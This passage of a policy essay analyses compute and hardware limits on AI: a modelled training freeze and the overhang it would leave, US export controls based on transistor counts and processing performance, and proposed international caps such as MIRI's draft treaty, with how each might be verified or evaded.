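Suppose governments freeze the size of the largest training run for five years and then lift the limit. On the scale of Ho and colleagues (2025), the best models were gaining 0.55 points a year, about 0.3 of that from better software. The world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. At that rate, it would grow 390-fold in five years. If the largest training run grew by the same factor when the limit ended, the score would rise by 0.168 × ln(390), or 1.0 points.

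| Points gained | No limit | Training frozen, chips still made | Training and chip production frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From software, over five years | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From more compute, over five years | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Jump after release | none | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total soon after release | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With chips still in production, lifting the limit would bring a jump almost as large as the 1.05 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Those two models came out nearly two and a half years apart, but this jump would take only as long as one training run, perhaps a few months. The machines would end up nearly where they would have been without the limit, and people would have had much less time to get used to them.

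Unused algorithms would make the jump larger, by 0.39 points if they were worth another factor of ten in large runs. Lifting the limit would also remove the bottleneck on automated research. With 390 times as many chips, a developer could run 390 times as many AI researchers, each with as many experiments as before, so it would no longer matter whether researchers can substitute for chips.

The calculation assumes that software improves at its usual rate during the limit. If the lack of large experiments halved that rate, software would contribute about 0.7 points instead of 1.5. The calculation also assumes that companies keep buying chips at the usual pace even though they can't use them for larger training runs. They might buy fewer, though they would still want chips to run models for customers.

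### Stopping chip production and using the time

The best reply to the overhang argument is that a limit on chip manufacturing leaves no stockpile to release (last column of the table). After five years, developers would have the same hardware as at the start, or less if some had worn out, and factories would need time to expand. The machines would be 1.3 points behind where they would have been without the limit, which is more than two years of progress at the usual rate. Designers could still prepare better chips on paper, so hardware might grow unusually fast in the years after the limit was lifted.

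The proposal to cut transistors has an advantage here over a rule that restricts only training, because it could also slow the growth of the hardware stockpile. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as one possible protection against a late breakthrough, although he doubted that anyone would want it. A limit only on the transistors in each robot would let the stockpile grow as before.

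Governments could also lift a limit in steps. A 390-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, so a cap that doubled every six months would spread the increase over more than four years. Carlsmith, who now works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, recommends something similar in an essay on restraining AI development. He wants restraint to continue at every new level of ability, with developers allowed to proceed when they can show that the next step is safe, rather than a single pause followed by a return to the race.

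A delay can be worthwhile even if machines later catch up with humans, provided people use it to make the machines safer. Carlsmith weighs this benefit against the harm of waiting longer for safe and very capable AI, which might prevent other disasters and cure diseases. He puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at roughly 0.1 per cent, and an average person's annual risk of dying at 0.75 per cent. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years would easily achieve that, because researchers would begin with the easiest safety problems.

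Carlsmith expects human safety researchers to be too few and too slow for the harder problems, and hopes that AI systems will do much of the work. Those systems need chips to run on and to use in their experiments. A hardware limit low enough to prevent automated research on more capable machines would probably prevent automated research on safer ones too, unless the law reserved some hardware for safety work and inspectors could distinguish that work from research on more capable machines.

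## Export rules that count transistors

Premise 6 is that governments can enforce a hardware limit on everyone. The United States has tried something narrower since 2022, and one of its rules uses transistor counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, wants to keep advanced AI chips from China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo. It isn't trying to keep machines less capable than people, and American companies may design chips with as many transistors as they like and sell them to other Americans. The rules are still useful evidence, because officials had to decide what they could infer about a chip from its transistor count, and companies have had four years to look for ways around the controls.

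### Total processing performance

The legal limit itself is on performance. Since 2023 BIS's main measure has been total processing performance (TPP). A US tariff note published by Gomsa (2026) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, summed over all the processing units on the chip. Each step counts as two operations, so TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. NVIDIA's H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Without the multiplication by bit length, halving the bit length would double the chip's score. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

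Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), exporters need a licence to send a data-centre chip to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, is just over the limit at 4,992. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also needs a licence if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The H100's performance density is about 19. This second test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine to match a large one.

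BIS had already had to revise its first limit, from October 2022, which also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. NVIDIA responded to that limit with the H800, an H100 with slower connections that it could legally sell in China. BIS recalls in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it learned some chips outside the first limit were nearly as good for training AI models. The 2023 limit covers those chips too.

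### Why 50 billion transistors was too many

Most AI chip designers do not own factories. They send their designs to foundries, such as Taiwan's TSMC, which make chips for many customers. A customer who secretly works for a barred company can lie to the foundry about what a chip will do.

In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. Such a product was highly likely to need a licence, whatever the customer claimed. The foundry then had to find out who would use it and for what. If doubts remained, the foundry had to ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

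In January 2025 BIS concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also reach the performance limit, and that the warning sign did not help foundries with those chips. The table uses NVIDIA's chips to estimate how far off the 50 billion figure was. Its last column shows how many transistors a chip would need to reach a TPP of 4,800 at the same ratio of TPP to transistors as the chip in that row. The TPP figures for the H100 and the two Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, are estimates from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The others are calculated from NVIDIA's published speeds.

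| Chip | Year | TPP | Transistors (billion) | Transistors needed for a TPP of 4,800 (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 2,000 | 21.1 | 51 |
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 54.2 | 52 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 80 | 24 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 36,000 | 208 | 28 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 54,000 | 208 | 18 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 | 336 | 12 |

A threshold of 50 billion transistors suited the chips of 2017 to 2020. But the H100 had been on sale for about a year when BIS chose that threshold, and a chip of its design could reach the performance limit with half as many transistors. Rubin gets even more TPP per transistor because TPP fully counts its fast 4-bit arithmetic. A real chip with 12 billion transistors would probably perform somewhat worse than the table implies, since every chip needs some transistors for control and communication.

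### The line at 30 billion

The January 2025 rule put the burden of proof on the manufacturers. It covers logic chips, meaning processors as opposed to memory, made with roughly the 16-nanometre generation of manufacturing or anything newer. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that such a chip is a restricted data-centre chip, and can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. The chip's designer is one that BIS has approved or that counts as authorised.
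2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises over time. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a law firm's summary, gives a limit of 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later, but no figure for 2028.

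The transistor count matters mainly for designers that BIS doesn't already trust, and most large Western designers never need it. BIS approved 33 designers at the start, including NVIDIA, Apple, Intel, Tesla and Boeing, along with 24 packaging companies. To be authorised, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in an embargoed country, and agree to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS every quarter. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about the designer, with questions such as whether the buyer seems to be paying too much or has given a freight company as the final destination.

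A chip that passes the transistor count is still illegal to export if it exceeds the performance limit. Passing only lets the foundry stop presuming that the chip exceeds that limit. At the H100's ratio of performance to transistors, a chip needs about 8 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 1,600, and its performance density would be far above 5.92. Chips with between 8 and 30 billion transistors can therefore pass the count and still exceed the performance limit.

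BIS could close this gap by lowering the threshold to 8 billion, but the rule would then cover ordinary products such as Apple's A17 Pro phone chip, which has 19 billion transistors. Ordinary processors also gain transistors with each generation, which is presumably why the threshold for packages without high-bandwidth memory rises over time. But newer AI chips get more performance from each transistor, which is a reason to lower it. With Rubin's performance per transistor, a chip just under the 2029 threshold would have a TPP of about 16,700, more than an H100, although without high-bandwidth memory it would often have to wait for data. Anyone writing a transistor limit for robots would face the same conflict.

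### How a foundry counts

The legal term for the number that manufacturers compare with these lines is the "aggregated approximated transistor count". Nobody has to count individual transistors. For each piece of silicon in the package, the manufacturer multiplies the density of the manufacturing process by the area, then adds up the results:

count = (density × area of first piece) + (density × area of second piece) + …

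Suppose a package contains two pieces of silicon of 190 square millimetres each, made with a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. Each piece counts as 19 billion transistors, and the package as 38 billion. The package exceeds the limit of 30 billion if it has high-bandwidth memory, and otherwise exceeds the 2027 limit but not the 2029 one. Either piece would be under all of these limits if packaged alone.

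The estimate can be higher than the true number because designers rarely fill a whole chip as densely as the process allows. The test is therefore cautious, since a chip that passes on the estimate would also pass on a real count.

The count presumably leaves out memory. A 16-gigabyte stack of high-bandwidth memory contains about 128 billion transistors. If those counted, no package with such memory could pass, and BIS would have had no reason to set a separate limit for packages without it.

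### Why BIS counts transistors at all

BIS chose to check the transistor count because a foundry often can't check a chip's performance. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and even with the file it can be hard to work out how fast the finished chip will run. But the foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and how large the chip is. BIS said the foundry can verify the process immediately, and that the transistor count can be verified if the foundry and the packaging company talk to each other.

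The rule applies to the final package because one package can contain several pieces of silicon, as NVIDIA's Blackwell does. BIS describes how a dishonest customer could get around a limit on each piece by combining chips in secret. The customer orders chips just below the transistor line from a foundry, which has no reason to be suspicious. The chips then go to a separate packaging company, which combines several of them into a product that exceeds the performance limit.

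BIS wrote that the danger of false claims by designers was real. A few months earlier, in October 2024, the research firm TechInsights had taken apart an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei and found silicon made by TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei.

Counting by package has a similar weakness, because a buyer can put many packages on a circuit board and many boards in a building. Until November 2026, the rules on individual chips did little to limit the total computing power a Chinese company could use.

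### Selling the H200 to China

Meanwhile, the US government had loosened the limit on individual chips. On 8 December 2025, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that companies could sell NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government. The H200 has the same 80-billion-transistor processor as the H100, but more and faster memory. The H200's TPP is over three times the 4,800 at which the licence requirement begins.

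The BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026), which took effect on 15 January, introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse these applications. Sellers must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. A seller's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half its shipments of that product for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips perform as described.

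The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made abroad must enter the country before they can go to China, as the law firm Pillsbury points out. The government can tax them when they enter. The tariff note published by Gomsa covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory speed between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, along with a second, even narrower range. The H200 falls in the first range and the MI325X in the second. A transistor count could not have distinguished the H200 from the H100, because the two have the same processor and differ only in memory.

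The strict limit on chips of this class lasted a little over three years. The government ended it in January 2026 because it preferred to allow the sales, although the military uses of AI that BIS had given as its reason had not changed. Any limit that people impose carries this risk, unlike a limit set by physics.

### Renting chips in other countries

A company that can't buy a chip may still be able to use one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* lists three ways in which Chinese companies obtained advanced computing power despite the controls:

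- They rented chips in data centres outside China.
- They had chips diverted to China through other countries.
- They designed their own chips and had foreign foundries make them.

Chinese companies can get around a limit on chip exports by renting chips abroad, much as a robot can get around a limit on its own chips by connecting to a network. From October 2023 BIS restricted exports "for an entity" based in China, but many companies took this to cover only physical deliveries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but many did not need to, because Chinese companies could rent them where they were.

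BIS responded in November 2026 with a rule on remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a foreign data centre will give companies from China or other embargoed countries access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. Data centres that share work count as one, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among several sites. The rule can also cover chips that a data centre already owns if their use changes.

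The threshold of twelve million TPP is fairly low. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s or H200s exceed it. At Rubin's TPP, 86 chips would exceed it, while a single cabinet of 72 would not. As written, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

BIS also claims that its 2023 wording always covered renting, at least where the Chinese company was a data centre's main user. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advised companies to report themselves if they had read the wording more narrowly.

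Enforcing the threshold requires chip sellers to find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use. The November rule also requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

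### The transistor rule in late 2026

The presumption about advanced chips stayed in place through all these changes. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval by about eight months, to 31 December. BIS expected about 20 more designers to be approved as a result.

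The November rule kept the presumption but reduced the role of the transistor count. A foundry can no longer overcome the presumption by counting transistors if the designer or its parent company is in China, in certain other listed countries, or in one of the five countries with new licence requirements. According to National Law Review, such a designer must generally have approved or authorised status. BIS had introduced the count as a check that does not depend on trusting the customer, but for the customers it trusts least, it now relies on the designer's identity.

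Chip companies had asked for a simple test, and BIS wrote that the January 2025 rule answered a common request in public comments for more detailed guidance on how to tell whether a chip exceeds the limit. The companies' complaints are mostly about cost and who gets left out. Holland & Knight expects a significant new compliance burden for designers, foundries, sellers and cloud companies. It also warns that designers based in Israel cannot become authorised, so their business will suffer immediately unless BIS has already approved them.

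Industry had more success against the broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. According to Arnold & Porter's *Rescind And Replace* (2025), the rule met significant resistance from American companies, and three days before most of it was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would withdraw it. BIS did not formally do so until the November 2026 rule.

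### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The best Chinese AI models have stayed only a little behind the best American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. Leading models gained 0.55 points a year on the combined scale of Ho and colleagues, so seven months is worth about 0.32 points. A developer using the same methods with about a seventh of the training compute would fall that far behind (e^(0.32/0.168) ≈ 6.7).

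That calculation does not show that the controls caused the lag. Chinese companies differ from American ones in money, staff and access to data, and some started late. However, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

DeepSeek is also the best-known example of what a company can do with restricted hardware. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slowed connections that NVIDIA had made for China. By the company's own account, the final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves most of the arithmetic. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, and it reserved part of each chip for managing the slow connections so that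 the rest could keep calculating. On the usual formula, the run took:

6 × 37 billion weights × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 1/150 of the largest runs of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, which may have needed far more computation. With 757 H100s, just within the new threshold for rented chips, a company could still repeat DeepSeek's run in about five months.

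A shortage of chips explains some of DeepSeek's choices, such as its work on slow connections, but software was improving quickly everywhere. Ho and colleagues measured a sixfold yearly gain across leading models in general, and most of their developers could buy any chip they liked. Companies with more chips can also copy an efficient method once DeepSeek has published it, and then get more out of it. These facts weaken the argument that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

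Another argument against the controls is that they encourage China to build its own chips. Huawei sells Ascend AI processors, and in May 2025 BIS warned companies worldwide that using them might break US law. According to Arnold & Porter, BIS believed that the chips' makers had probably used American software or equipment and so had probably needed licences. If so, China's substitutes still depended partly on the technology that the controls restrict. We can't easily tell how much the controls sped up their development, because China's government had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

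Defenders of the controls can reply that nobody has yet tried a strict limit. Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally until November 2023 and rent better chips abroad until November 2026. Since January 2026 they have also been able to buy the H200 from sellers with a licence. Smugglers brought in more chips. BIS reported persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and conceded that its rules had not entirely prevented diversion. On this view, a stricter limit would have produced a lag longer than seven months.

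This is plausible, but it supports export controls more than it supports the proposal to cut transistors. The United States wants to stay ahead of China, and a seven-month lead achieves that for as long as it lasts. People who want to stay ahead of machines need them to stay below a fixed level of ability. If American models passed that level in January, Chinese models with the same lag would pass it in August.

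## Proposals to cap computing worldwide

US export rules do not limit what American companies may build, so they fall short of the worldwide limit that premise 6 requires. The most detailed plan for such a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably wipe out humanity. The plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article.

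The United States and China would lead the coalition of countries that sign. A technical body would run inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either leading country could veto its decisions. The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so it aims to keep machines less powerful than people, not necessarily less capable at every skill.

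### The draft treaty

The treaty contains three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training a new model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP requires approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. They chose 10^24 FLOP because it is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek's V3, and they don't expect models of that size to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025. The largest training runs that year were about 500 times bigger. The 10^22 threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. The limit on further training applies to the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the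 weights of many of these, so a treaty can't stop people from running them, but it might keep people from making them much more capable.

For a monitored run, the developer would have to use only methods on an approved list and show inspectors all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above 10^24 FLOP.

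A training limit is easy to ignore if nobody knows who has the chips. The treaty therefore allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or in one network, outside monitored sites. At 16 bits, that is:

16 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. The number also fits the training limits. If the chips run at 8-bit precision and spend half their time calculating, they do 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations per second. At that rate they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

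This hardware limit would not by itself keep machines behind people. If Carlsmith is right that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match a brain, anyone could own hardware as fast as 16 brains without inspection. In a note to *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, Cogliati observes that MIRI's limits seem designed to prevent superintelligence rather than AGI, since he, Byrnes and Yudkowsky (who co-founded MIRI) all think a good home computer could probably run an AGI. The treaty relies on nobody having the software to run one.

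Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it to a declared site. Owners would keep their chips, though a small firm might have to put them in a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. The leading countries could limit yearly production to stop any country from stockpiling chips, leaving the treaty and quickly training a superintelligence.

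People could keep using existing AI models at the declared sites, but inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was secretly training new ones. One way to do this is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

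### Why the treaty restricts research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but include it because they expect a compute cap alone to become less effective over time. They assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five H100s after one year and to less than one after three. After about five years it would reach a single RTX 4090, the gaming card that Byrnes considered. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if possible.

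Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that, or a completely different way of building AI that needs few chips, could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

The treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training methods that work outside monitored sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

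To check compliance with the ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues think only hundreds of people may be critical to progress. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work and kept in touch with them. But millions of people know the basics of AI, and the ban would have to last until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades.

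### A looser cap and a much stricter one

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed far higher limits in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its policy chapter, "How to not build AGI", recommends capping the total compute that goes into an AI model's output at 10^27 FLOP, twice the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. If those runs grow as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, they would reach the cap in about seven months.

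Aguirre would also limit an AI system's running speed to 10^20 FLOP/s, the 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s or 25,000 Rubin chips. This limit is meant to stop a system from improving itself very quickly, which could get out of control even if every training run stayed within the rules. MIRI's treaty has no comparable limit on running finished models.

Under the rules for counting compute in Keep the Future Human, the total for a distilled model includes the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. A developer therefore couldn't train a model above the cap and then legally sell a small copy of it.

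Aguirre doubts that caps this high would prevent a dangerous AGI, so he also proposes legal liability. Developers would be liable for any harm done by a system that is highly capable, general and able to act on its own, even if they were not careless. They could avoid this strict liability by building systems that lack one of those properties, or by showing that a system is safe.

He wants to build much of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could stop working after a certain number of calculations unless its owner obtained a new licence, or it could refuse to connect to chips that are not on an approved list. It could also prove roughly where it is. An inspector's computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so:

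greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the reply ÷ 2

If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

Cogliati wants a return to computers like those of 1985. In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, he compares the 512-kilobyte machine he would accept to an Atari 520ST or a Macintosh 512K. Chips with features 10 micrometres wide would be enough for a desktop computer as powerful as a Commodore 64, and features of 0.35 micrometres would be enough for one like a Cray-1. Under MIRI's treaty, by contrast, a chip counts as advanced only if it is made with a 28-nanometre (0.028-micrometre) process or finer.

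If the safe level is a Cray-1, the 512-kilobyte machine doesn't meet Cogliati's own thousandfold margin for clusters. Sixteen of these machines have as much memory as one Cray-1, and a thousand have about 60 times as much.

| Proposal | What it caps | Level | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training of new models | 10^24 FLOP | Existing AI models, and new ones for approved uses |
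| Scher and colleagues | Hardware outside monitored sites | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | Phones, home computers and small groups of AI chips |
| Keep the Future Human | Compute behind an AI model's output | 10^27 FLOP | Every AI model trained up to early 2025 |
| Keep the Future Human | Speed at which an AI system runs | 10^20 FLOP/s | Any system that uses fewer than about 100,000 H100s |
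| Cogliati | Every computer | 512 kilobytes and 8 megahertz, with a thousandfold margin for clusters | Word processing, spreadsheets, text email and simple games |

Cogliati's hardware limit is the only one in the table that is lower than every estimate of the brain's computing power. It is also the only one that would require people to give up their phones and laptops.

### Why enforcement might work

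AI chips are easier to control than software because few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three firms make most high-bandwidth memory. China has its own suppliers, but they are also few and large. Inspectors could recognise an AI chip by its large amount of fast memory and its circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, so they wouldn't need to track phone chips.

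Large clusters are also hard to hide. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. The buildings that house them are visible from space. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect serious difficulty with those below 100. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

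Inspectors therefore cannot detect from a distance everything the treaty forbids. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Governments would need sales records, inspections and informants to find clusters of that size.

Nuclear arms control treaties have also faced the problem of verification. The countries that banned most nuclear tests in 1963 left out underground tests because these were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, a numerical cap somewhat like MIRI's. A cap on AI would be harder to check in one respect, because a training run doesn't shake the ground as an explosion does.

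Chips with built-in reporting would make inspections easier, but the technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand attacks by a capable government. Until then, inspectors would need physical access to the chips.

### Hidden chips and scattered training

Tracking new chips is much easier than finding the ones already sold. Some were smuggled and have no reliable records, and others are in military sites that governments don't want foreigners to visit. *The Closing Window*, a paper by Peter Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, points out that an honest government has to convince its rivals that it has no hidden chips. It also warns that governments might stockpile chips if they expect a ban.

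If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the chips that exist now will make up less than 3 per cent of it in three years. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still matter despite this small share, because a forbidden training run requires a certain number of chips, however many others there are.

Developers may not need to keep their chips together either. In distributed training, computers at different sites each do part of the work and combine their results over a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that spreads 100,000 H100 chips across 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each. Even modest progress in distributed training could force inspectors to monitor small sites in ways owners would find very intrusive.

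Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concluded that a determined developer could exceed existing and proposed training limits using groups of chips too small to require registration. Rahman works at MIRI, so the finding counts against his own institute's proposed treaty. The conclusion relies on extrapolation, since the largest published distributed training run used about half of the 10^24 FLOP that the treaty allows.

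Most of his remedies involve tracking where chips are. He recommends a register that records who owns each chip and every transfer. Distributed training needs more chips than ordinary training because it wastes some computing power, and a good register would make it hard to collect enough of them unnoticed. He would also limit the memory of unregistered groups of chips, reward whistleblowers, and allow inspections at short notice. The current draft of the treaty includes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total memory of 16 H100 chips.

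These measures might work for some time, but distributed training is improving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if it continues to scale up, inspectors could lose the ability within a decade to physically detect the largest training runs.

Faster chips also cause a problem for the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The treaty measures clusters by TPP, the metric used in US export rules, and two Rubin chips already exceed the limit by that metric. If the limit stays where it is, ordinary computers will eventually reach it. If governments raise it, people can own more powerful hardware without inspection. The treaty's ban on designing better AI chips is meant to avoid this choice, but chips for games and phones could still become good enough for AI.

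A cap on training has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model, and nobody knows when that will be. A model needs far less hardware to run than to train. *The Closing Window* estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk, so a government could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

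### The benefits of AI that nobody builds

A cap would delay whatever good more capable AI could do. Scher and colleagues admit this, but answer that people would keep the AI they already have. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expects that smaller AI models built as tools would still support an enormous industry under his caps. In an earlier version of the essay, *Close the Gates* (2023), he wrote that if some benefits require superhuman machines, humanity can still choose to build them later. Carlsmith supports some restraint but suspects that tools will make up for less of the lost benefit than Aguirre hopes.

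How long a delay is worthwhile depends partly on whose interests count. Carlsmith describes a 2026 analysis by Bostrom that considers only people alive today. They die at a steady rate, and a safe superintelligence might save many of them, so Bostrom finds that a delay of more than a few years is generally not in their interest. MIRI, by contrast, is prepared for a delay of decades. Carlsmith objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. Including them makes a longer delay worthwhile.

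### The temptation to cheat

If one country obeys the cap, its rival can gain an advantage by breaking it. Many people therefore compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be more like a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, so each wants to cooperate if the other will.

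He illustrates this with two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, it is 10 per cent. To compare the choices, suppose a world led by your country is worth 1, a shared world 0.75, a world led by the rival 0.5, and extinction 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Your country can then expect:

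| Your country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival is holding back on AI development or rushing it. A treaty with good inspections could therefore be stable, because neither side would want to be the first to break it.

The result depends on both governments believing in the danger. If one thinks the risk of extinction is 1 per cent whatever anyone does, then with the same values it does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Governments can also change after an election or a coup. If countries refuse to cooperate, the treaty provides for sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt their AI projects. Carlsmith expects the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes may be needed as a last resort, which adds a risk of war between major powers.

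### Surveillance and power

A worldwide cap gives governments new powers to watch people. Aguirre argues that his version would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, because it covers large clusters and relies on the chips to report their use. But his main provisions include no general limit on research into better algorithms, and he admits that such algorithms could require a lower cap or make compute largely irrelevant.

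MIRI's treaty would last longer because it restricts research. But checking research is far more intrusive than counting chips, since a research project can be a few people with computers in an ordinary office. According to Carlsmith, the surveillance needed to be highly confident that no such project exists anywhere would be much scarier than that needed to control chips.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They expect that without a treaty, a private company would build superintelligence, and that between one and ten people might control it, if it could be controlled. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of some nuclear research. The comparison is fair for data centres, but much less so for AI research, which far more people can do.

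Approving new models would also be difficult. Inspectors have to see how the developer made a new model to judge whether it is safe, and Carlsmith doubts that the United States would show its most valuable methods to a body that includes Chinese officials. The treaty forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but they could still remember what they read.

### A rough measure of danger

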